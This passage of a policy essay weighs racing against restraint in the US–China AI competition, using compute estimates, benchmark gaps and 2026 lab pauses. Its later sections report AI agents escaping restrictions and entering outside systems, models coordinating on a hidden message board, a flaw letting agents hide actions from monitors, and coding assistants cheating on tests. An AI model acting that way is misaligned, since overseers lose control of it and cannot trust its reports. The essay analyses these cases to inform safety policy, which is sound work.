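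A more serious objection is that the argument depends on the Party keeping its present outlook. Its leaders have changed their view of the world several times in a hundred years and might do so again, particularly with AI advisers wiser than any human. The reply is that superintelligence would let them prevent further change, which is the lock-in argument again. But if a handful of people end up holding power in either country, the liberal habits of the wider society matter less than whether those few want to keep learning. Xi's successors might be less interested in learning than whoever held power in Washington, but comparing national cultures cannot establish that.

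The argument also compares Chinese rule with the best possible future, but v depends on how it compares with a victory for one's own side. Suppose the best future is worth 100, a Chinese-led one 5 and a misaligned catastrophe 0. If an American victory would achieve 100, v is 0.05. If it would achieve only 10 on average, because Americans too would miss most of what is possible, v is 0.5, even though the Chinese-led future is still worth 5.

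### Worse than extinction

A rival victory could also be worse than a misaligned catastrophe, in which case v is negative. 80,000 Hours says that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or "possibly even worse". It adds that simulated people, if they can suffer, might be especially easy to tyrannise, because a regime about to lose control of a simulation could reset it to an earlier point.

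Davidson goes further and leans towards thinking that a human takeover would on average be worse than an AI takeover, though he calls his work a rough research note and is not confident in it. He argues that the AI systems of early 2025 were kinder and more honest than most people, because their developers rewarded them for it, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness. If an AI seized the world, its training to accept human control must have failed, but he considers this only moderate evidence that its other values are bad. A person who seized the world would probably be unusually ruthless and self-absorbed. Some such people are sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with merely strange goals would have no reason to torture anybody. Davidson also expects people to make more mistakes than AI when dealing with threats and binding commitments, where one mistake could be ruinous.

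He himself raises the strong objection that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, where they are rewarded for results, and could acquire drives that have little to do with human welfare. Such an AI might fill the universe with things that nobody values. He also compares the possible rulers by how well they would use the future, without giving special weight to whether the people alive at the time survive. So someone who wants her children to live can accept everything he says about sadists and still prefer the human ruler.

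Davidson's argument only partly applies to a rival victory. A Chinese victory need not involve a coup by one person, although China's system concentrates power so heavily in its leader that it comes closer to Davidson's case than most. If ruthless people are the ones who seize power, they are as likely to do it with an American AGI as with a Chinese one. The argument therefore lowers v only to the extent that a rival victory is more likely to leave a single cruel person in charge.

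Clare Harris analysed survey data from several countries on how common extreme vindictiveness is. The main results are based on the 1,084 people who remained after filtering. Participants read statements such as "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", and said how long the punishment of deserving people should last and what share of humanity deserved it. About 16–19% of the Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with about 10–14% of the Americans, although most people in China are atheists or agnostics.

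A sceptical reader found a table in the supplementary material according to which a quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 58% of all people deserved unbearable pain forever. This figure was unreliable because the table covered all 2,980 participants, including those who had failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or given impossible years of birth. Among the participants who passed the filters, a quarter of the Chinese respondents still thought that at least 10% of people deserved this. The reader was only partly satisfied, because if careless answers were more common in the Chinese sample, some had probably got through the filters.

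The researchers replied that careless clicking could hardly produce their headline figures. To count, a person had to agree with the statement about hell, choose "Forever" (the last of eleven options for duration), and say that at least 1% of people deserved the punishment. The share who met all three conditions stayed much the same when the researchers dropped all their attention checks. This answers the objection about careless clicking, but it is weaker evidence that the difference between the two countries is real, since that difference is only a few points and people may read such abstract questions differently in different languages.

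Even a real difference would be little evidence about v, because the Chinese public would not be in charge after a Chinese victory. Leaders are not a random sample of citizens, and nobody has asked the Politburo these questions. If something like one person in eight in either country would create hell if they could, there is some chance that such a person ends up in power whichever country wins. That chance makes both victories worse, and it lowers v only if it is larger on the Chinese side.

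### How v depends on moral outlook

For someone who cares only about people now alive, v is probably high, since most of them would survive a Chinese victory, perhaps with better medicine and more money. If she thinks their lives would be four-fifths as good as after an American victory, her v is 0.8. Lock-in hardly affects this figure, because she gives no weight to what happens after these people die. But the figure assumes that a misaligned AI would kill them. If it took control but left them alive, with lives worth 4, compared with 8 under Chinese rule and 10 after an American victory, her v would fall to (8 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.67.

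For someone concerned mainly with the far future, v depends mostly on lock-in and on how much of the possible value each winner would lose. It can be close to zero even if nobody under the regime is miserable. It also depends on what would follow extinction. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop advanced technology before the Earth became uninhabitable. Extinction would then lose less value than it seems to, and a permanent regime would compare worse with it because the regime would prevent this second attempt. But a misaligned AI that outlived humanity would probably prevent it too, so the argument lowers v only to the extent that the AI might destroy humanity and then stop functioning.

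Valuing liberty separately from welfare lowers v. Suppose half the value of an American victory lies in people's welfare and half in their freedom to govern themselves, and that Chinese rule would preserve four-fifths of the welfare and none of the freedom. Then v is 0.4, compared with 0.8 on welfare alone. However heavily a person weighs liberty, its loss alone cannot push v below zero, because the dead have no liberty either. Someone who expects tolerable lives under the regime can get a negative v only by believing that subjection is in itself so bad that it would be better if nobody were alive. Some people believe this about their own lives, but anyone who acts on it in a race makes the same choice for billions of others.

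## How likely restraint is to hand victory to the rival

A rival victory, however bad, counts against restraint only to the extent that restraint makes it more likely. In the inequality, g is the amount by which racing raises a country's chance of being first. It depends on how far ahead the country is, how much of its lead restraint would use up, and how hard the rival is trying. If the United States is two years ahead and a safety rule delays it by a week, g is close to zero, and even someone who dreads Chinese rule has little reason to object to the rule. If it is three months ahead and pauses for six months, g could be very large.

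### How far ahead American models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every leading model on the index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model.

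Later estimates mostly compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a fair stand-in for comparing the two countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, but it misses any Chinese company that keeps its best model to itself. The size of the gap also depends on how it is defined. Epoch AI put open models four months behind on average between January and late May 2026, using a lenient test that counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The difference in scores was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the frontier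 since September 2024.

The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set of tests, fixed before it saw any results, the model was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. In three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model scored 96–97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. But on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so these tend to overstate its ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private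 tests can overstate the gap, because people running them on Chinese models often rely on outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

In July 2026 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the gap in hacking ability. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June, did about as well on short tasks as closed models four months older, and got about as far in simulated attacks on whole networks as a model nearly seven months older. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and against assuming that open models would soon match the large jumps that two closed models made in April. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, using the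 newer GLM-5.3.

Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, found that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in scores rather than time, since a small difference in scores can take months to make up. But that doesn't explain why the Stanford report found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, while China never led on Epoch's index.

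Most of this evidence suggests a lead of four to eight months in published models. American companies don't always release their strongest systems, as Epoch notes, so the true gap may be larger. The lead was also measured while the follower could study the leader's papers, query its models and sometimes steal its secrets. If the leader slowed down, the follower would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. A three-month American pause might then shorten the lead by less than three months.

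### How many chips each side has

The American advantage in compute, the chips and computing time used to build and run AI, looks much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, in China, which is a sevenfold advantage. The gap is wider when counted by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies held over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, about fourteen times the share of all Chinese companies together, which was just over 5%. But the Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total.

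China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main producer, to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

American export policy could close the gap much faster. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

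### A tenfold advantage and a 2% cost

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, is the best-known attempt to compare the cost of safety with this advantage. Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he thinks is worth one to two years. He then estimates what the safety laws under discussion would cost. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, not retaliate against whistleblowers, and check whether their models can help cause mass casualties.

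Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar checks on budgets that Alexander puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same. He estimated that training GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion, so the checks would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the true figure to about 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expects to be demanded next. If each training run costs 2% more, an American model that could have been 10 times as big as China's best can be only about 9.8 times as big.

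This loss is easier to judge when expressed as time. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, a 2% loss amounts to three to six days. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing power sold grows about 2.5 times a year, and at that rate the loss amounts to eight days.

Alexander's conclusion about these laws would hold even if the advantage were only fivefold rather than tenfold, because a 2% cost takes the same few days off a small lead as off a large one. But with a smaller lead, the country could accept less additional delay before the rival caught up.

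Whether restraint would hand victory to the rival depends on how much compute each side puts into a single project, which national totals don't show. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends the forecasting group's own scenario for the arrival of superintelligence, gives the United States 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%. But the American chips were divided among several companies. Google had about 15% of the world total and OpenAI 5–10%, while China's DeepSeek had barely 1%. If China gathered chips worth 10% of the world total in one national project, and the leading American company had 15–20%, that company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute. The group's scenario therefore has China just three to six months behind through 2028. A six-month American delay could erase that lead, though a delay of six days would make almost no difference.

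The 2% figure is also less certain than the arithmetic. Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules eventually pass. If each added 10% of the original cost, training would cost twice as much and a tenfold advantage in compute would become fivefold. By his own conversion, America would lose roughly four to seven months, about as long as its measured lead in models. He answers that export policy matters far more. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, 10 times as much with it, and about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. This is a good reply to officials who oppose safety rules and favour chip sales, as he says some do, but not to hawks who oppose both.

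He also assumes that the race is for the best model, though he describes Beijing as accepting a lag of a year or two in models and hoping to win by putting AI into factories, drones and weapons sooner. Rules that burden every school or small business that uses AI could hurt America in that contest, and he cites a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination as an example. The safety rules he defends apply to only a handful of developers.

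Some restraints might even lengthen the lead. Companies required to guard their models against escape also end up guarding them against Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. If these effects are large enough, g is negative for these rules, meaning they reduce the rival's chance of winning. A country that wants to win should then adopt them even if it cares nothing about misalignment.

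Alexander's calculation is a convincing defence of modest laws. It cannot show that stronger restraint would add little to China's chance of winning, and he does not claim that it does. He notes that most people who want a pause want one that also binds China.

### What a few months would cost

Rough arithmetic shows what happens when restraint causes a delay of months instead of days. Suppose the best guess is that the United States would finish four or eight months ahead if it raced, and that breakthroughs, thefts and chip sales could lengthen or shorten that lead, with a standard deviation of six months. A normal distribution then gives the chance that the United States finishes first. The last column gives the break-even risk when the baseline risk of catastrophe, m, is 10% and a Chinese victory is worth half as much as an American one (v = 0.5).

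| Expected lead when racing | Time given up | Chance of being first, racing | Chance of being first, restrained | g (points) | Break-even risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 week | 75% | 74% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 months | 3 months | 75% | 57% | 18 | 9.3 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 75% | 37% | 38 | 19 |
| 8 months | 1 week | 91% | 90% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 8 months | 3 months | 91% | 80% | 11 | 5.2 |
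| 8 months | 6 months | 91% | 63% | 28 | 13 |

With an eight-month lead, spending three months on safety is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of misaligned catastrophe by more than 5.2 percentage points. With a four-month lead, it has to lower the risk by more than 9.3 percentage points. Even a six-month delay with a four-month lead leaves a 37% chance of being first, because much else could go wrong for China.

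The standard deviation is a guess, and the results depend on it. If it is three months, giving up three months of an eight-month lead raises the rival's chance of winning by only 4 percentage points instead of 11, because the remaining five months are almost certainly enough. Giving up three months of a four-month lead raises it by 28 points instead of 18. Giving up part of the lead is therefore much safer for someone confident that the lead is long than for someone equally confident that it is short.

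A strategist in Beijing can use the same table. If China is four months behind, she would give it a 25% chance of being first, and three months of Chinese restraint would lower that to 12%. She may conclude that caution is too risky for China in particular.

### Whether China is racing

All this assumes that China is also racing to build AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race comes largely from American companies, investors and officials. It is based on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". According to the article, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that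 this was just a sales pitch. People have since used the idea of a race to argue for larger military budgets and against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests.

A claim can be true even if people profit from it, so the article's evidence about China matters more. The AI+ Initiative, which the article describes as China's most comprehensive AI strategy, is about using AI across industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is far from a crash programme. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The strongest evidence is that the government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's chips in one place, which a state project to build AGI by the American method would need. Epoch AI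 estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

China's treatment of the H200 seems to fit this picture. Washington decided to allow exports of the chip, but TIME reported that Chinese customs at first blocked them. A government that believed the future depended on reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to turn away the best chips on offer, though it might do so for a few months to protect Huawei's sales or bargain for better terms. In April, Epoch AI still described Nvidia as preparing to export H200s to China. The scale of smuggling suggests that Chinese companies, at least, want all the chips they can get.

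Other evidence suggests that some people in China are racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they are pursuing AGI, although Transformer points out that their companies spend a fraction of what American ones do. Alexander doubts that Chinese leaders believe in superintelligence, but makes an exception for DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Published plans also provide little evidence about secret programmes, or about what Beijing would do if an American system began to improve itself rapidly. Aschenbrenner expected the Party to "wake up" to AGI at some point. If it did, it could build on the work of Chinese companies, which already trail American ones by only months.

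If China is not racing now, a three-month American delay probably sets the United States back less than the table suggests, since China is devoting fewer chips and researchers to closing the gap. But American policy could push China to race. In the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the opening line of the *AI Action Plan*, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

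### Between racing and giving up

The least demanding alternative to racing is for the leader to use part of its lead for caution, without an agreement with China. The downside is roughly the one in the table. The leader can also lengthen its lead first. AI Futures Project thinks that spending a few hundred million dollars on enforcing export controls could preserve a strong American lead until 2035 or beyond. Without that enforcement, it expects a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. By the group's account, enforcement could allow time for a good deal of caution. It could also tempt Washington to use the whole lead to win by a larger margin, and it would probably make Beijing more suspicious of any later offer to cooperate.

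Unilateral delay becomes riskier the longer it lasts. AI Futures Project expects China to make chips in significant numbers by the early 2030s if enforcement stays weak, and says China will be in a strong position if superintelligence doesn't arrive until then. China also has more electricity to spare, which TIME suggests could be critical once it has the chips. A year's pause in 2027 might therefore shrink the lead over China by more than a year.

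If the United States and China slow down together, neither has to fall behind. More than four-fifths of the world's recent AI computing power is in these two countries, so an agreement between them would cover most of it. Each would need to know that the other was complying. Large data centres are easier to find than most weapons laboratories because they use so much power, and chips that report their location would help inspectors as well as customs officers. AI Futures Project explains why America would win a race, but says it would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing and agreed on a framework for developing AI responsibly.

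Verification would be necessary even if America raced and won. It would still have to prevent China from later building an AGI that could, for example, disable American nuclear command. It could use force or an agreement with inspections, but a lead of a few months may not be enough for force to work, and an agreement would need most of the same inspectors that a slowdown would need today.

The countries could instead build AGI together. Each would then have a share in the result, and neither would need to cut corners to beat the other. But they would have to share secrets, agree on whom the system should obey, and trust that neither was running a second project at home. A joint project that succeeded would also concentrate enormous power in one institution, which is what Caplan feared from a world government.

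Deterrence requires much less trust. Each government could threaten to sabotage any foreign project that came close to superintelligence, by hacking its data centres or, in the extreme case, bombing them. If both believed the threat, neither could gain by racing ahead. But each would have to know how close the other was, and a mistaken guess could start a war.

### The proposals of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who two years earlier had hoped for an "eternal 1991", published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators resemble the less burdensome measures in Alexander's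 calculation. Coordinating the pace could be a much greater burden, because American companies that slow down together keep their places relative to one another but lose some of their lead over China. Global cooperation is therefore essential to the other proposals, but it is also the hardest for companies to carry out.

On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios and Reuters reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build. The next day, according to CBS News, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The talks are some evidence against the claim that the two governments can't discuss AI, but so far they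 give an American official little reason to expect China to slow down if America does.

### If verification fails

Hawks raise a serious objection: an agreement that China secretly broke would be worse for America than open racing, because America would slow down while believing it was safe. The record on tracking chips is discouraging. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a pattern that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips smuggled to China ranges from the equivalent of 290,000 Nvidia H100s to 1.6 million. If America cannot tell to within a factor of five how many of its own suppliers' chips have been smuggled to China, it may also struggle to count the chips in a hidden Chinese data centre. Even if inspectors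 found every chip, they would still have to work out what each one was computing.

The risk from cheating depends on its scale. A secret project using a tenth of China's chips would have about 1% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022, and would need a remarkable discovery to overtake even a slowed American programme. The risk grows if the pause is long, if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, or if spies can steal a finished model. Inspections therefore have to catch a violation while the other side still has time to respond, but they don't have to be perfect.

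Hawks also argue that small leads don't last. AI Futures Project thinks that companies and countries constantly learn one another's algorithmic secrets, and one theft of a finished model could wipe out eight months of work. Someone who expects this may want the longest possible lead and no delays, but speed does not protect a lead from theft, and a laboratory in a hurry may guard its models badly. If theft is the main danger, months spent on security could improve the chance of winning more than the same months spent on training.

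The strongest case for giving up no lead time comes from a very fast intelligence explosion, in which a lead of weeks might turn into total superiority. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an older Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander grants that being first would then be decisive. Otherwise, he argues, AI would be more like electricity or the stealth bomber, and a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI and could catch up. But nobody could check and correct a system that improved itself thousands of times overnight, and everyone he knew who expected such a leap also expected it to end in disaster. A hawk who relies on that scenario to make g large therefore also has to accept a high chance of misaligned catastrophe, which reduces the value of winning. She can still favour racing if she thinks a few more months of caution would not make such a leap safer.

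## How much misalignment risk racing adds

Losing time through restraint is worthwhile for a country only if it makes a misaligned catastrophe less likely. Nobody has measured Δ, the misalignment risk that racing adds, so its size is unknown. There are good reasons to think haste is dangerous, and in 2026 competing AI companies provided some evidence of how they behave under pressure, but neither is enough to put a number on Δ.

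### How haste could lead to a loss of control

More money cannot always speed up alignment research. Researchers find a failure, work out its cause, try a remedy and check whether it still works in the next model, and doubling the staff does not halve the time this takes. If a race brings AGI forward by a year, they have a year less to do this work. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks there is little time as it is. In *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, his chapter of a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*), he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He also says that building systems that know what people want is getting easier, but making them care about it is harder, and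 no comprehensive solution exists.

Safety work also competes with other work for people and chips. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a new monitoring system in which automated detectors check what a model does and pass suspicious cases to more thorough investigators. OpenAI estimated that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A competitor without monitoring could run about a fifth more work on the same chips.

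A laboratory in a hurry may also withhold safety research that others need and fail to protect its models from theft. A developer that discovers why its models deceive their testers could help everyone by publishing the finding, but doing so might reveal how it trains them, and a government might classify the work. If the finding stays secret, other projects will have to discover the same flaw themselves, perhaps in a system too capable to correct. Theft adds risk because a thief may use a model more recklessly than its developer would. Brundage cites a RAND assessment that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers.

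Racing also shortens the testing before a system goes into use. According to Brundage, outside testers in 2025 typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that testing had become more efficient, but argues that if that were the whole explanation, companies would have fixed more of the known or easily discovered problems before release. His examples are a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users, and coding assistants that cheated on programming problems.

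Neither of those failures threatened humanity. Using a system inside the laboratory may pose a greater risk of catastrophe from misalignment than releasing it to the public, because a system that helps with AI research could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about its own safety.

Finally, a developer in a race may be unwilling to stop after a warning. Suppose a model lies to its testers, and it would take two months to find out whether this was a fluke or the sign of a hidden goal. A developer with a two-year lead could stop for that long and still be well ahead, but a developer with a two-month lead would lose all of it, perhaps because of a fluke. Game theorists have modelled how far such pressure leads competitors to neglect safety.

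Brundage thinks competition makes four kinds of crisis more likely: a war that automated systems escalate before people can intervene, a preemptive war, a catastrophic attack using AI, and a loss of human control. Only the loss of control belongs in Δ. He also thinks that competition has many benefits and that common standards each side can verify could make it much safer. His chapter gives good reasons to believe that Δ is above zero but doesn't estimate it.

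### What competing companies did in 2026

Anthropic has explained most openly how competition can weaken a promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that older versions of the policy committed the company to pausing if it lacked the necessary safeguards.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since February 24, whether Anthropic commits to a delay depends on its competitors. The commitments cover models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors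 at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is what most people mean by a race.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by an employee who takes much of the responsibility for the change, says the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar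 ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the abandoned commitments include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

Anthropic says that in some circumstances it would stop if it had no competitors but will continue because it has them. It may be right that pausing alone would do more harm than good, but this is still direct evidence that competition makes developers less willing to stop.

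Later that year, however, both companies stopped some of their work after AI agents they were training or testing escaped their restrictions and entered other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays". In an August 31 post, Anthropic said that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. After another escape in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised.

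OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access barred, and disclosed this in a statement three weeks later (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). On November 17, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

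On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, which will make up some of the lost time. It adds that Anthropic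 has dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, which suggests a large backlog of security work.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week pause is therefore a real sacrifice, since it equals half the lead of a company three months ahead.

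The pauses therefore count against the claim that developers in a race never stop after a warning. They are weaker evidence that competition does no harm. Before the July break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Only afterward did it extend monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months during training, OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, which the company discovered only because of the break-in. OpenAI was willing to stop after a serious failure, but it had not put in place the safeguards that might have prevented it. Haste or an ordinary oversight could explain that, and there is no way to tell which, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in 2026 without Anthropic as a competitor.

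The pauses also did not show what a company does when its competitor speeds up, because both companies slowed down in the same few months. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that the companies felt able to slow down partly because Chinese developers were falling behind. If so, a comfortable lead allowed them to be cautious, much as Anthropic's policy implies. Another commenter asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, though it would not explain why the company moved so many people to other work.

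A company may also have commercial reasons to want a slowdown. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a sceptical blog post, quotes Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow down so that alignment research can keep up. It remarks that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in.

The record on secrecy is better than the theory would predict. OpenAI allowed two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review its internal systems. According to The Straits Times, the reviewers reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

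### From companies to states

All of this concerns competition between firms, and only some of it applies to states. OpenAI and Anthropic answer to the same courts, their customers can leave after a scandal, and the company that comes second may still make a great deal of money. A government that expects to lose its independence if it comes second has a much stronger reason to ignore a warning, and military secrecy would help it hide the warning. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. Congress could slow both companies at once, but no legislature can bind both the US and Chinese governments.

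In other respects, competition between companies may be worse than competition between countries. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at up to 6–12 months, longer than the gaps between American companies, so a given delay uses up a smaller share of the country's lead than of a leading company's. A government could also merge its leading developers into one project, which would end the race among them even if the country were still racing a foreign rival, and might leave more time for safety than there is now.

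If governments adopted Anthropic's rule, the United States and China could end up racing at the most dangerous stage. If China were behind, it would have no duty to wait unless its competitors were already careful. The United States would slow down for safety only until its lead was no longer significant, and both countries would then go as fast as they could, close together. An agreement that binds both avoids this. A Fudan University commentary on a laboratory's proposal for a pause explains that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. The proposal therefore requires laboratories in several countries to stop together, subject to verification.

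### Racing now and being careful later

Aschenbrenner thinks controlling superintelligence is a solvable problem. In response to the argument that racing leaves less time to solve it, he argues that America should move fast now to build a comfortable lead, so that it can slow down during the intelligence explosion, when care matters most.

A month of safety research at the critical stage could be worth much more than a month today, which strengthens this argument. Researchers could then study the dangerous systems directly and use AI to do much of the work. Suppose that a month of caution now removes 0.3 percentage points of risk and a month at the critical stage removes 1 point. A country that skips four months of caution now adds 1.2 points of risk. If it later spends all four months on safety, it removes 4 points, so racing has lowered the total risk by 2.8 points and Δ is negative. If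 it spends only one of those months on safety, racing has added 0.2 points, and if it spends none, racing has added 1.2 points.

But an advocate of racing who claims both extra safety and a higher chance of victory from the same added months of lead is counting those months twice. In the rough estimates given earlier, a country with an expected lead of four months had a 75% chance of being first, and one with eight months had a 91% chance. If racing lengthens the lead from four months to eight and the country then uses four of them for alignment, its chance of being first falls back to 75%.

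The leader also has to be willing to stop. Anthropic's policy is a promise of this kind, and its six-week delay suggests that a developer can voluntarily give up some of its lead. But the leader would have to stop just when its systems were improving fastest and each extra month of lead would bring the most power. It would not know exactly how far behind the rival was. People who had argued for years that losing would be a disaster might find it hard to decide they were far enough ahead. And if the rival speeds up in response to the race, the eight-month lead may never exist.

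### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Advocates of racing also reply that slowing down would slow alignment research, and the events of 2026 give them some support. Researchers could not have used the chatbots of 2022 to study how hundreds of AI agents cooperate to break out of a secure environment, and OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A careful laboratory that falls behind may also lose its chance to study the most advanced systems, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for not wanting to pause alone.

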